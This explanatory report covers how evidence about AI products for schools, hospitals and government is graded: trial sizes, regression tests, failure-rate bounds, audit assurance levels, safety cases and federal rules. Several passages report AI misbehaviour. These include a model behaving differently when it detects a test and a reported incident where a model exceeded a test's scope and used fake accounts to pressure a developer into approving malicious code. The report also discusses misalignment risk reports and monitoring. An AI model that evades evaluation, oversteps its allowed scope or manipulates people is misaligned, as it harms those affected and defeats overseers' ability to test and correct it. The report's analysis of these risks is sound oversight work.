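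A rating is still useful when it may no longer apply to the current version of a product. In the earlier example, a district gave an untested tutor a 10 percent chance of raising reading scores, and a good rating could lift that to 31 percent. If the district thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the trial still applies to the current version, its estimate should be about 20 percent. The most it should pay then falls from about $9 per pupil to $6.

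### Ways to keep evidence up to date

Short trials make small effects harder to detect. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 0.06 SD over a 36-week school year and the gain builds up steadily. After ten weeks, the gain is only 0.017 SD. The number of pupils a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a trial that needed 4,400 pupils over the full year would need about 56,000 over ten weeks. A test written to match those ten weeks of lessons would detect the gain with fewer pupils, but such tests also tend to overstate a product's benefits.

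Short trials work better for outcomes that change quickly, such as teachers' time. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes one that will run in English colleges from February to May 2027. Some departments will get a short guide to planning lessons with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, while others continue with whatever AI they already use. Teachers will record their planning time every week. The trial tests advice about using AI, and that advice may still apply after Microsoft updates the version of Copilot that teachers have in February.

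**Repeated local pilots** test the version of a product that a district has. Education Week (2018) published a proposal for districts to try software in some of their schools, compare the results with other schools, and pay in full only if pupils gained as much as the vendor had promised. But a district that randomly assigns 1,000 pupils and has their autumn scores can reliably detect only gains of about 0.13 SD or more, twice what a typical programme achieves. Ten such districts using the same version and the same test could pool their results and detect 0.04 SD. A state could provide the coordination this would require.

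**Regression tests** are much cheaper than trials. The vendor keeps a fixed set of, say, 500 pupil questions, runs them through the tutor before and after each update, and has people or software mark the replies. If the tutor gave away the answer in 25 replies before the update and in 100 after it, the vendor can find out within a day that something important has changed. But these tests measure what the software writes, so they can't show that pupils learn from it. They are most useful for a product that has already done well in a trial, because they can show whether it still behaves as it did then.

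**Payment tied to outcomes** has the big advantage of covering whatever version pupils used, including unannounced updates, but it exposes good vendors to bad luck. Suppose the district with 1,000 pupils will pay only if the tutor group does better by at least 0.10 SD. The vendor of a useless tutor would be paid about 1 percent of the time, but a vendor whose tutor has a true effect of exactly 0.10 SD would be paid only half the time. If that tutor costs $20 per pupil to supply, the vendor has to charge $40 to break even on average. Paying part of the price regardless of results, or judging several districts together, would reduce this risk.

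### Bellwether's advice to accept lower tiers

In July 2026, the education consultancy Bellwether published its *State Education Agency Resource Guide*, which notes that formal research is slow and that few independent bodies evaluate AI tools. For tools that change rapidly, the guide suggests that states use the "promising" tier and the bottom tier, which it says allow more flexibility "without compromising on evidence".

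GovTech reports that the majority of the 150 most-used classroom tools in American schools in late 2025 had no evidence that the federal tiers recognise, although products built for schools were more likely to have it than general consumer products. A state that required evidence from the top two tiers would have almost no AI products to choose from, and the few it could buy might have changed since their trials.

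But accepting lower tiers of evidence doesn't stop results from going out of date when the model changes. A correlational study that compares this year's heavy users with light users is just as tied to this year's model as a randomised trial, and it takes just as long if it relies on the annual state test. It is also easier to distort, as the studies that counted only regular users showed. A rationale doesn't go out of date when the model is updated, but only because it contains no results.

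The phrase "without compromising on evidence" is hard to defend for the bottom tier. In i3, 15 percent of the ideas that needed no prior evidence succeeded, compared with about half of those that needed at least moderate evidence. Even allowing for the other advantages of the better-funded projects, accepting the bottom tier means losing real information. i3 had no equivalent of the promising tier, so its results provide little evidence about that half of the advice.

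Rationales may be even less reliable for AI than for other products. After Bastani's trial, a vendor could reasonably have argued that a tutor should give hints and withhold answers. Then Cao and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from GPT-5 on 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. Both findings may be right, since the students and tasks were different, but a vendor could cite whichever one matched its product.

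*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that every published meta-analysis of AI in education has found substantial benefits. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of earlier studies. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at an Indiana community college, audited 14 of the 39 and found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three extra hours of teaching a week with AI to students who had no extra teaching. A journal has retracted one of the 39, but the 14 that O'Neill audited have more than 3,000 citations between them. The bottom tier requires a rationale based on research, and these papers could supply one for almost any AI product.

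Bellwether's other recommendations are better and make up for some of this. It wants states to ask vendors what regression tests they run when a model or prompt changes, to consider outcome-based contracts, and to keep evaluating products after buying them. But these recommendations don't include a deadline. Germany's health apps show that a provisional status can work when it ends on a fixed date. A state could copy that by accepting the bottom tier for one year, in a few schools, with a comparison group. It couldn't use section 1003 money for this, because the law already rules out the bottom tier for those funds.

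### England's EdTech Evidence Board

England has tried having a panel judge school software. The Department for Education paid the Chartered College of Teaching, the professional body for teachers, to set up an EdTech Evidence Board and test it from April 2025 to March 2026. The college had first surveyed possible users. Its *EdTech Evidence Board Project* reports that 96 percent of educators thought such a board would be helpful and 83 percent of companies were interested in taking part. Those answers didn't commit anyone to using or joining the board, and the mailings of research to English schools showed that teachers can value evidence without using it.

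In the pilot, each company submitted a portfolio of evidence it had chosen itself. Trained reviewers assessed the portfolio, and seven appointed board members then had to approve the outcome. According to the college's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*, one of the seven is the head of BESA, the trade association for companies that sell to schools. That gives the board useful knowledge of the industry, but it also gives sellers influence over the ratings.

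The board doesn't use a ladder. The college's *EdTech Evidence Glossary* (2025) sorts evidence into three categories and holds that no single type is ideal:

| Category | Examples | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Logic model, literature review | The product could work in theory |
| Experiential | Interviews, case studies, usage data | People can use it in a way that might work |
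| Empirical | Test scores, quasi-experiments, randomised trials | People can use it that way, or it does work |

A school buying a reading tutor mostly wants to know whether pupils will read better, and some types of evidence are much stronger than others for answering that question. Other questions need different evidence, and interviews are the right way to find out why pupils avoid a feature.

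The college's draft rules, *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), set six conditions a product must meet before review, including data protection, safety and accessibility. Reviewers then apply six main criteria. Five cover matters such as the company's use of research, the need for the product and users' experiences. Only the sixth covers positive effects on teachers or pupils, and it doesn't require a comparison group. Under it, reviewers also check whether the company has looked for harm, for example to motivation or wellbeing, which isn't part of the ESSA tiers. This check is useful because a product can do harm that doesn't show up in average scores, as when the Turkish teachers' chatbot lowered motivation without changing them.

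The results came out in September 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that the evidence was often "fragmented" and that most of the companies' claims were "impossible to substantiate". These companies had volunteered and chosen what to submit, so products from companies that didn't take part probably have even less evidence to support them.

Two weeks later the government said it would consult on a certification scheme for school software. It has not set a start date or standards, and it is unclear whether companies would have to take part (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*).

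### The national testbed

The government is also paying for new evidence, which the board could not supply. In January 2026 it announced a national testbed, which FE Week reported would involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges from September. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* sets out two stages. Up to 100 products, some using generative AI, will get a rapid evaluation. Up to 15 of the most promising will then move to randomised trials or other large studies, for which the foundation is providing £7 million, or about £470,000 each if all 15 go ahead.

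This is better designed than a portfolio review because the companies don't choose which results to submit. Picking the best 15 of 100 quick evaluations will favour products that were lucky as well as good, so their gains will probably shrink in the second stage, as happened when the foundation retested its own promising programmes. The second-stage results will be more reliable.

The products will also keep changing between the two stages. It would be better to let companies update their tutors than to freeze them until the second trial ends, because schools would then be testing something out of date. The organisers would require companies to record every change and run the same regression test each time, and would compare pupils' results before and after the larger changes. A certificate could then list the versions pupils used in the trial, and expire when the company made a change of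 the kind that voids a rating.

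## Why safety claims need a different ladder

A school with such a certificate would know roughly how much pupils gained on average, but very little about how often the tutor does something seriously wrong, such as giving dangerous advice to a child who writes about self-harm. Serious harms that are rare barely change an average. If a tutor harmed one pupil in 1,000 enough to lower that pupil's score by 3 SD, the average would fall by 0.003 SD, far too little for any school trial to detect.

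Counting the harmed pupils instead doesn't help much. The smallest trial that can earn a strong rating has 350 pupils, 175 of whom use the tutor. If the tutor seriously harms one user in 1,000, there is an 84 percent chance that none of the 175 is harmed. The vendor could then truthfully report that the trial found no harm, even though a city that gave the tutor to 20,000 pupils should expect it to seriously harm about 20.

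Michigan's fraud software would have been easy to check because most of its findings were wrong. Rarer failures take more tests to find.

### How many clean tests it takes

To test a safety claim, a vendor can run the tutor many times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

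(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the tutor fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The table applies this to a district where 10,000 pupils each send the tutor 20 messages a week.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Possible failures per week in the district |
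|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But even 30,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 20 failures a week. That rate might be acceptable if a failure is a misspelled word, but not if it is dangerous advice.

Software can generate 30,000 replies quickly, but a person marking them at two minutes each would need 1,000 hours. A single failure also raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the vendor would then need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim. After fixing the fault, the vendor needs to test on new questions, because a clean result on the old ones may show only that the fix works for those questions.

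Some harms also happen without the product. Pupils become distressed for many reasons, so a trial has to show whether distress is more common among those who use the tutor. Suppose the tutor raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 pupils in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, and very few education trials are that large.

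### When the tests don't resemble real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they are a fair sample of what real users do. Both assumptions fail easily. A vendor that asks 1,000 questions 30 times each has 30,000 replies, but if the tutor treats a given question the same way every time, the vendor has only 1,000 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times higher than the 3 in 30,000 obtained by counting every reply.

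Changes in use matter just as much. Suppose the vendor tested the tutor only in English, and pupils then start writing 1 percent of their messages in Spanish. If the tutor fails on 5 percent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. The tutor itself hasn't changed, so the regression tests described earlier wouldn't reveal the problem.

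A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but never in a test it detects, and it detects 95 percent of tests. Of 30,000 tests, only 1,500 would show how it behaves with real pupils, and there is a 22 percent chance that it would pass all 1,500. If it detects every test, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this possibility among the limitations of its own safety argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Cotra (2026) raises a related worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

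One recent test did find failures, partly because it gave the model a lot of freedom. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

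Nine in 43 is 21 percent, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. At that rate, a test of only ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of finding nothing, which would have understated the danger. A test can also overstate the danger of real use. The 21 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who get the model with its safeguards on and rarely ask it to break into a network.

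Newer models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. The test scores would be the same in either case, but a hospital could expect the improvement to carry over to its own wards only if training was the cause.

### Grading the audit

When tests can't settle a question, an outside auditor can examine how the developer builds, checks and controls its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) for such audits, which would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

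| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | Usually a few weeks | Replies and written reasoning from several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities and interview key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
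| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff in many departments | Repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed its release rules | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, and any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Monitor models and computing use continuously and review big decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
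| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus training data, computer hardware and facilities | Use several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Completely new ways of cheating, and hardware that was compromised before delivery |

The level shows how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company with an AAL-3 audit therefore isn't necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1 audit, and a buyer still has to find out what the audit concluded.

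Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They estimated that AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, the last two only if large investments began soon. They intended AAL-4 for very demanding uses, such as checking that the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

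They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would keep ratings from outlasting the version they were based on.

### Cost, supply and independence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A large AI developer can easily afford any of these, but a vendor selling a reading tutor for $30 per pupil would need all the revenue from 10,000 to 20,000 pupils to pay for one AAL-1 audit. It makes sense to audit the developer once and let everyone who builds on its models use the result. The vendor would still have to test the tutor with its own instructions, filters and users, which the developer's audit wouldn't cover.

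There may also be too few auditors. AAL-2 calls for accredited organisations, and AAL-3 calls for several of them to work for years. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Many people with the right skills already work for AI developers, and the paper's recommended waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers would slow hiring.

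The developer usually pays its auditor, just as vendors pay for their own ESSA badges. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and they call for research into other ways to pay them. But the proposal has its own conflict of interest, because several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted it.

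METR, a non-profit, has become the best-known outside reviewer of Anthropic's safety claims. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

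The last objection is the most serious, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The complaint about independence is harder to judge. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But in each of the reviews discussed below, METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

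Cotra thinks the discussion of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books because there are standard ways to record income. AI companies rarely make standard claims about safety that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests as described and still not know whether those tests measure the danger. This is a good reason not to infer too much from an assurance level, though audits would still catch companies that run their tests badly or misreport the results.

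### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Suppose the vendor of the reading tutor claims that it gives a harmful reply to fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages from distressed pupils. A filter is supposed to send those messages to a school counsellor. The safety case could have two parts:

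- The filter misses at most 1 in 100 of these messages.
- The tutor replies harmfully to at most 1 in 100 of the messages that the filter misses.

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. Each part needs about 370 clean tests, slightly more than the 300 in the table because both limits have to hold at once. The vendor therefore appears to need only 740 tests in total instead of 30,000.

The second part is the weak point because a vendor that tests the tutor on ordinary distressed messages assumes that it handles the messages the filter missed equally well. The filter and the tutor may both fail on a message full of slang. To test the tutor on 370 messages that the filter missed, the vendor might have to collect 37,000 messages from distressed pupils. Most of the saving therefore comes from an assumption, which a good safety case makes explicit so that a reviewer can challenge it.

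A rationale for the bottom ESSA tier can look like a safety case, but it needs no results from the vendor's own product. A safety case needs evidence about the system itself for each important claim. The vendor also has to consider what could go wrong, whereas a rationale only has to explain why the product should work. If the vendor overlooks a danger, testing elsewhere can't fill the gap in the argument.

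Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. That policy calls for an "affirmative case" with evidence about a model's abilities, alignment and safeguards, and the reasoning that connects them.

The August 2026 report is much more detailed. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.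 Several claims have their own sub-claims, and Anthropic lists reasons it might be wrong.

This structure makes the report easier to criticise than a bare statement that the models are safe, but it doesn't make the evidence good. Anthropic wrote the argument and chose what to include, so readers still need an independent opinion.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

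METR was much harsher about the evidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. In access and methods, the review falls short even of AAL-1, which requires auditors to run their own tests. But the public still learned from it that outside experts had read the full argument and didn't find it convincing, which Anthropic's own report couldn't have shown.

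METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low, partly because of their limited abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It still agreed because its own tests and other later evidence suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

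Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR helped by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

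### What single grade could a buyer have had?

Suppose a hospital wanted a single grade for Anthropic's July models, based on METR's October review. Three answers are defensible, and each could mislead.

| Possible grade | Why it is accurate | What a buyer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | METR and Anthropic both thought so | Someone has proved that the models are safe |
| Insufficient evidence | METR found the report far from adequate | The models are dangerous |
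| Below AAL-1 | METR only read the company's report | METR's opinion is worthless |

If the hospital could have only one grade, "insufficient evidence" would be the best choice, because an evidence grade should describe the evidence. But other developers' most capable models might well have received the same grade, and then it wouldn't help the hospital choose between them. A short statement would work better: "Low risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence does not rule out misalignment. Reviewers read the company's internal report and ran no tests."

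A statement that the risk is low must include the reason, because that reason may soon stop being true. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but if the risk is low because models have limited ability, that reason disappears as they improve. It may already have been disappearing by July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

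METR was assessing the risk of a catastrophe, but the hospital's most practical question is how often the software recommends the wrong dose. A model far too weak to cause a catastrophe can make that mistake every day. To find out how often it does, the hospital should go back to counting failures among cases like its own.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside audits may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent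 board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines for commitments that originally had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review.

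The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but it also lets a company choose its auditor before anyone knows what the audit will involve. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the December commitments don't specify how much auditors will see, how long they will work or whether their findings will be public. A company could meet its December deadline by hiring an auditor for a few weeks of AAL-1 work or for a multi-year AAL-3 engagement, and in either case announce that it had "hired an external auditor".

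Schools and hospitals could change that by asking their vendors for the audit's scope, date and conclusions, and how much access the auditor had. These institutions already buy products that use some of the six companies' models, and a vendor with many such customers would have good reason to pass the questions on to those companies.

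## Proposals and rules for grading evidence about AI systems

A county that gets answers to those questions still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for its intended use. Official guidance has mostly focused on risk. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, supports closer scrutiny of riskier and more capable systems. This helps a buyer decide how closely to examine a system, but not what counts as good evidence. Several newer schemes are meant to connect risk levels with standards for evidence.

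### A five-level ladder

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint, proposes five levels that any developer or buyer could use to describe the proof behind an AI system.

| Level | Evidence | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's tests on chosen or old data, and success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations, or tests on past cases kept back from development | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
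| 3 | An audit or peer review by outside experts | How the system behaves inside a real institution |
| 4 | A limited field trial with monitoring and a way to withdraw the system | Whether the results hold in other places and later years |
| 5 | Certification by a regulator or standards body, with continuing review | Nothing listed |

The level a buyer should require depends on the stakes. Shopping recommendations that people can ignore need only Level 1 or 2. A hiring screen needs a Level 3 audit and a monitored Level 4 pilot. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as welfare eligibility, need a Level 4 pilot and then Level 5. Systems with weaker evidence aren't supposed to be used for those purposes, but nobody enforces this or checks the levels vendors claim, so vendors could assign their own, as some do with ESSA tiers.

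The last column is the ladder's best feature, because a buyer who looks up a level learns what is still missing. The ladder's main weakness is that no level requires a comparison group. A Level 4 trial needs complaint logs and rules for stopping, which help spot harm but can't show that the system improved anything. Level 5 doesn't fix this, since a regulator may approve a product without seeing evidence of benefit, as the FDA does when it clears devices that resemble older ones. The ladder therefore suits safety claims better than efficacy claims.

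The preprint gives the example of a hiring screen piloted in two business units for six months. If the share of applicants selected from any group falls below an agreed level for two weeks running, the employer pauses the tool and investigates. A stopping rule is a good idea, but this one needs many applicants to avoid false alarms. Suppose ten people from one group apply each week, the tool selects 30 percent of them in the long run, and the agreed level is 20 percent. The chance of at least one pause in six months from random variation alone would be about 39 percent. Applying the rule to monthly totals would cause fewer false alarms.

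### Tiered certificates

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published by the Digital Trust Council, applies Akerlof's argument about second-hand cars to AI. It compares ten existing AI laws, standards and labels, none of which requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

One proposal would have independent bodies certify AI systems in tiers. The base tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of what happens to people when an institution uses the system. The proposal doesn't specify the number of tiers or what each would require, so nobody could use it to grade a product yet.

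A product with weak evidence of benefit could still get an entry-tier certificate, and its maker would have a commercial reason to aim higher. One model is LEED, which rates green buildings at four levels. Another is SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that spread because business customers demanded it. School buyers rarely made similar demands. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certificates will change little if buyers don't care about them. They want to build certification into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks.

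In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance goals.

### A framework for police, courts and prisons

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) leaves the grading to each agency. A team from the agency first screens out unacceptable uses, such as software that detains people without real human review, then rates the system's risk and its "opportunity", or likely benefit. The council is a think tank, and its funders for this work include Microsoft.

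| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Careful implementation, with extra safeguards and written approval | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Standard deployment, with basic safeguards | Evaluate costs and benefits before going further |

The opportunity rating has four parts: evidence, better performance, support from staff and the community, and cost. A risky system supported only by speculative claims should fall under "generally avoid". An agency can override that, but it has to consider alternatives and justify the decision in writing. The framework is cautious about risk, so even a score of 4 out of 10 could count as substantial risk.

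Substantial-risk systems need validation by experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency, a pilot of at least six months, and a full reassessment every year. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F*, a procurement guide, adds contract terms for all systems. The vendor must report any change to the product and revalidate it after updates, and the agency can refuse an update that changes the risk.

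These are good terms, but a small sheriff's office may have nobody who can negotiate them or judge a validation study. The Council on Criminal Justice leaves open whether states or professional associations should set up shared review bodies. They probably should, because otherwise the hardest work in the framework falls to the buyers with the least capacity to do it.

### Federal rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, jobs and government services.

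Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that compares its expected benefits with the existing process. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If the agency can't access the model, it can query the system and study the answers. It can also send test data to the vendor and ask for the results, but then the vendor runs the test itself.

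The memo sets no evidence levels or minimum accuracy and doesn't require a comparison group, so the official who signs largely decides how strong the evidence must be. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, but must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

The memo doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people, so its testing requirement probably wouldn't have applied to Michigan's fraud software even if a federal agency had used it.

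Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and withdrew four others. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had not published updated lists.

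Relabelling may have been correct in these cases, since an AI office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights. Hiring is less clear. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the government's personnel office wrote in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact. Under *The Evidence Ladder*, a hiring screen would need an outside audit and a monitored pilot. The federal classification depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. If staff follow a recommendation 98 percent of the time, it is hard to deny that the recommendation is a principal basis. Agencies could settle many of these cases by publishing how often staff overrule the software.

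### Powers that agencies already have

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that federal agencies already have the legal authority to keep evaluating AI after they buy it. Some of this authority comes from Congress, so the next administration can't cancel it as it could a memo. A 1993 law on government performance requires agencies to set goals and compare their results with them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programmes. Purchasing rules let them test what they buy and make contractors prove that it meets the contract.

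Ho and colleagues would use these powers to match the evaluation method to the risk. Every AI project would have performance measures. Projects under closer oversight would also have continuing quality checks, and the vendor would do much of the work. High-stakes projects would get rigorous pilots or randomised trials, which would provide the comparison group that the other schemes leave out.

The legal argument is convincing, but agencies have done little with these powers. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. One of the department's systems, which picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, beat every performance target, but no target measured false alarms. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, which had completed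 more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies, no longer exists. Ho and colleagues recognise that independence and money are the main obstacles, and suggest that charitable foundations pay for an organisation to run trials of AI.

Contracts can also block independent evaluation. One law school nearly signed an AI licence that banned any "test or review" of the product, but had the clause removed first. Ho and colleagues want such clauses to be unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects rights or safety. Federal purchasing guidance already calls for contracts that allow independent evaluation, but it doesn't bind counties or school districts.

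### Checking the schemes against past failures

The table compares the four schemes with problems that weakened ratings in education and health care.

| Past failure | Five-level ladder | Tiered certificates | Criminal justice framework | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors fund their own evidence | Outside audit at Level 3 | Certifiers with no conflict of interest | Independent validation of risky systems | Reviewer from inside the agency |
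| Studies count only regular users | Teams must ask who was missing | No rule | Pilots should cover the full range of cases | No rule |
| The bottom tier never expires | Public plan for the next level, but no deadline | No deadline | Formal decision after the pilot, but no maximum length | Pilots have no fixed limit, and waivers are renewable |
| Ratings outlive the product | Continuing review at Level 5 | Continuing evaluation, but no expiry rule | New validation after updates | Reassessment after significant changes |
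| Reviewers disagree | No rule | Regular checks that certifiers are consistent | Each agency decides | Each agency decides |

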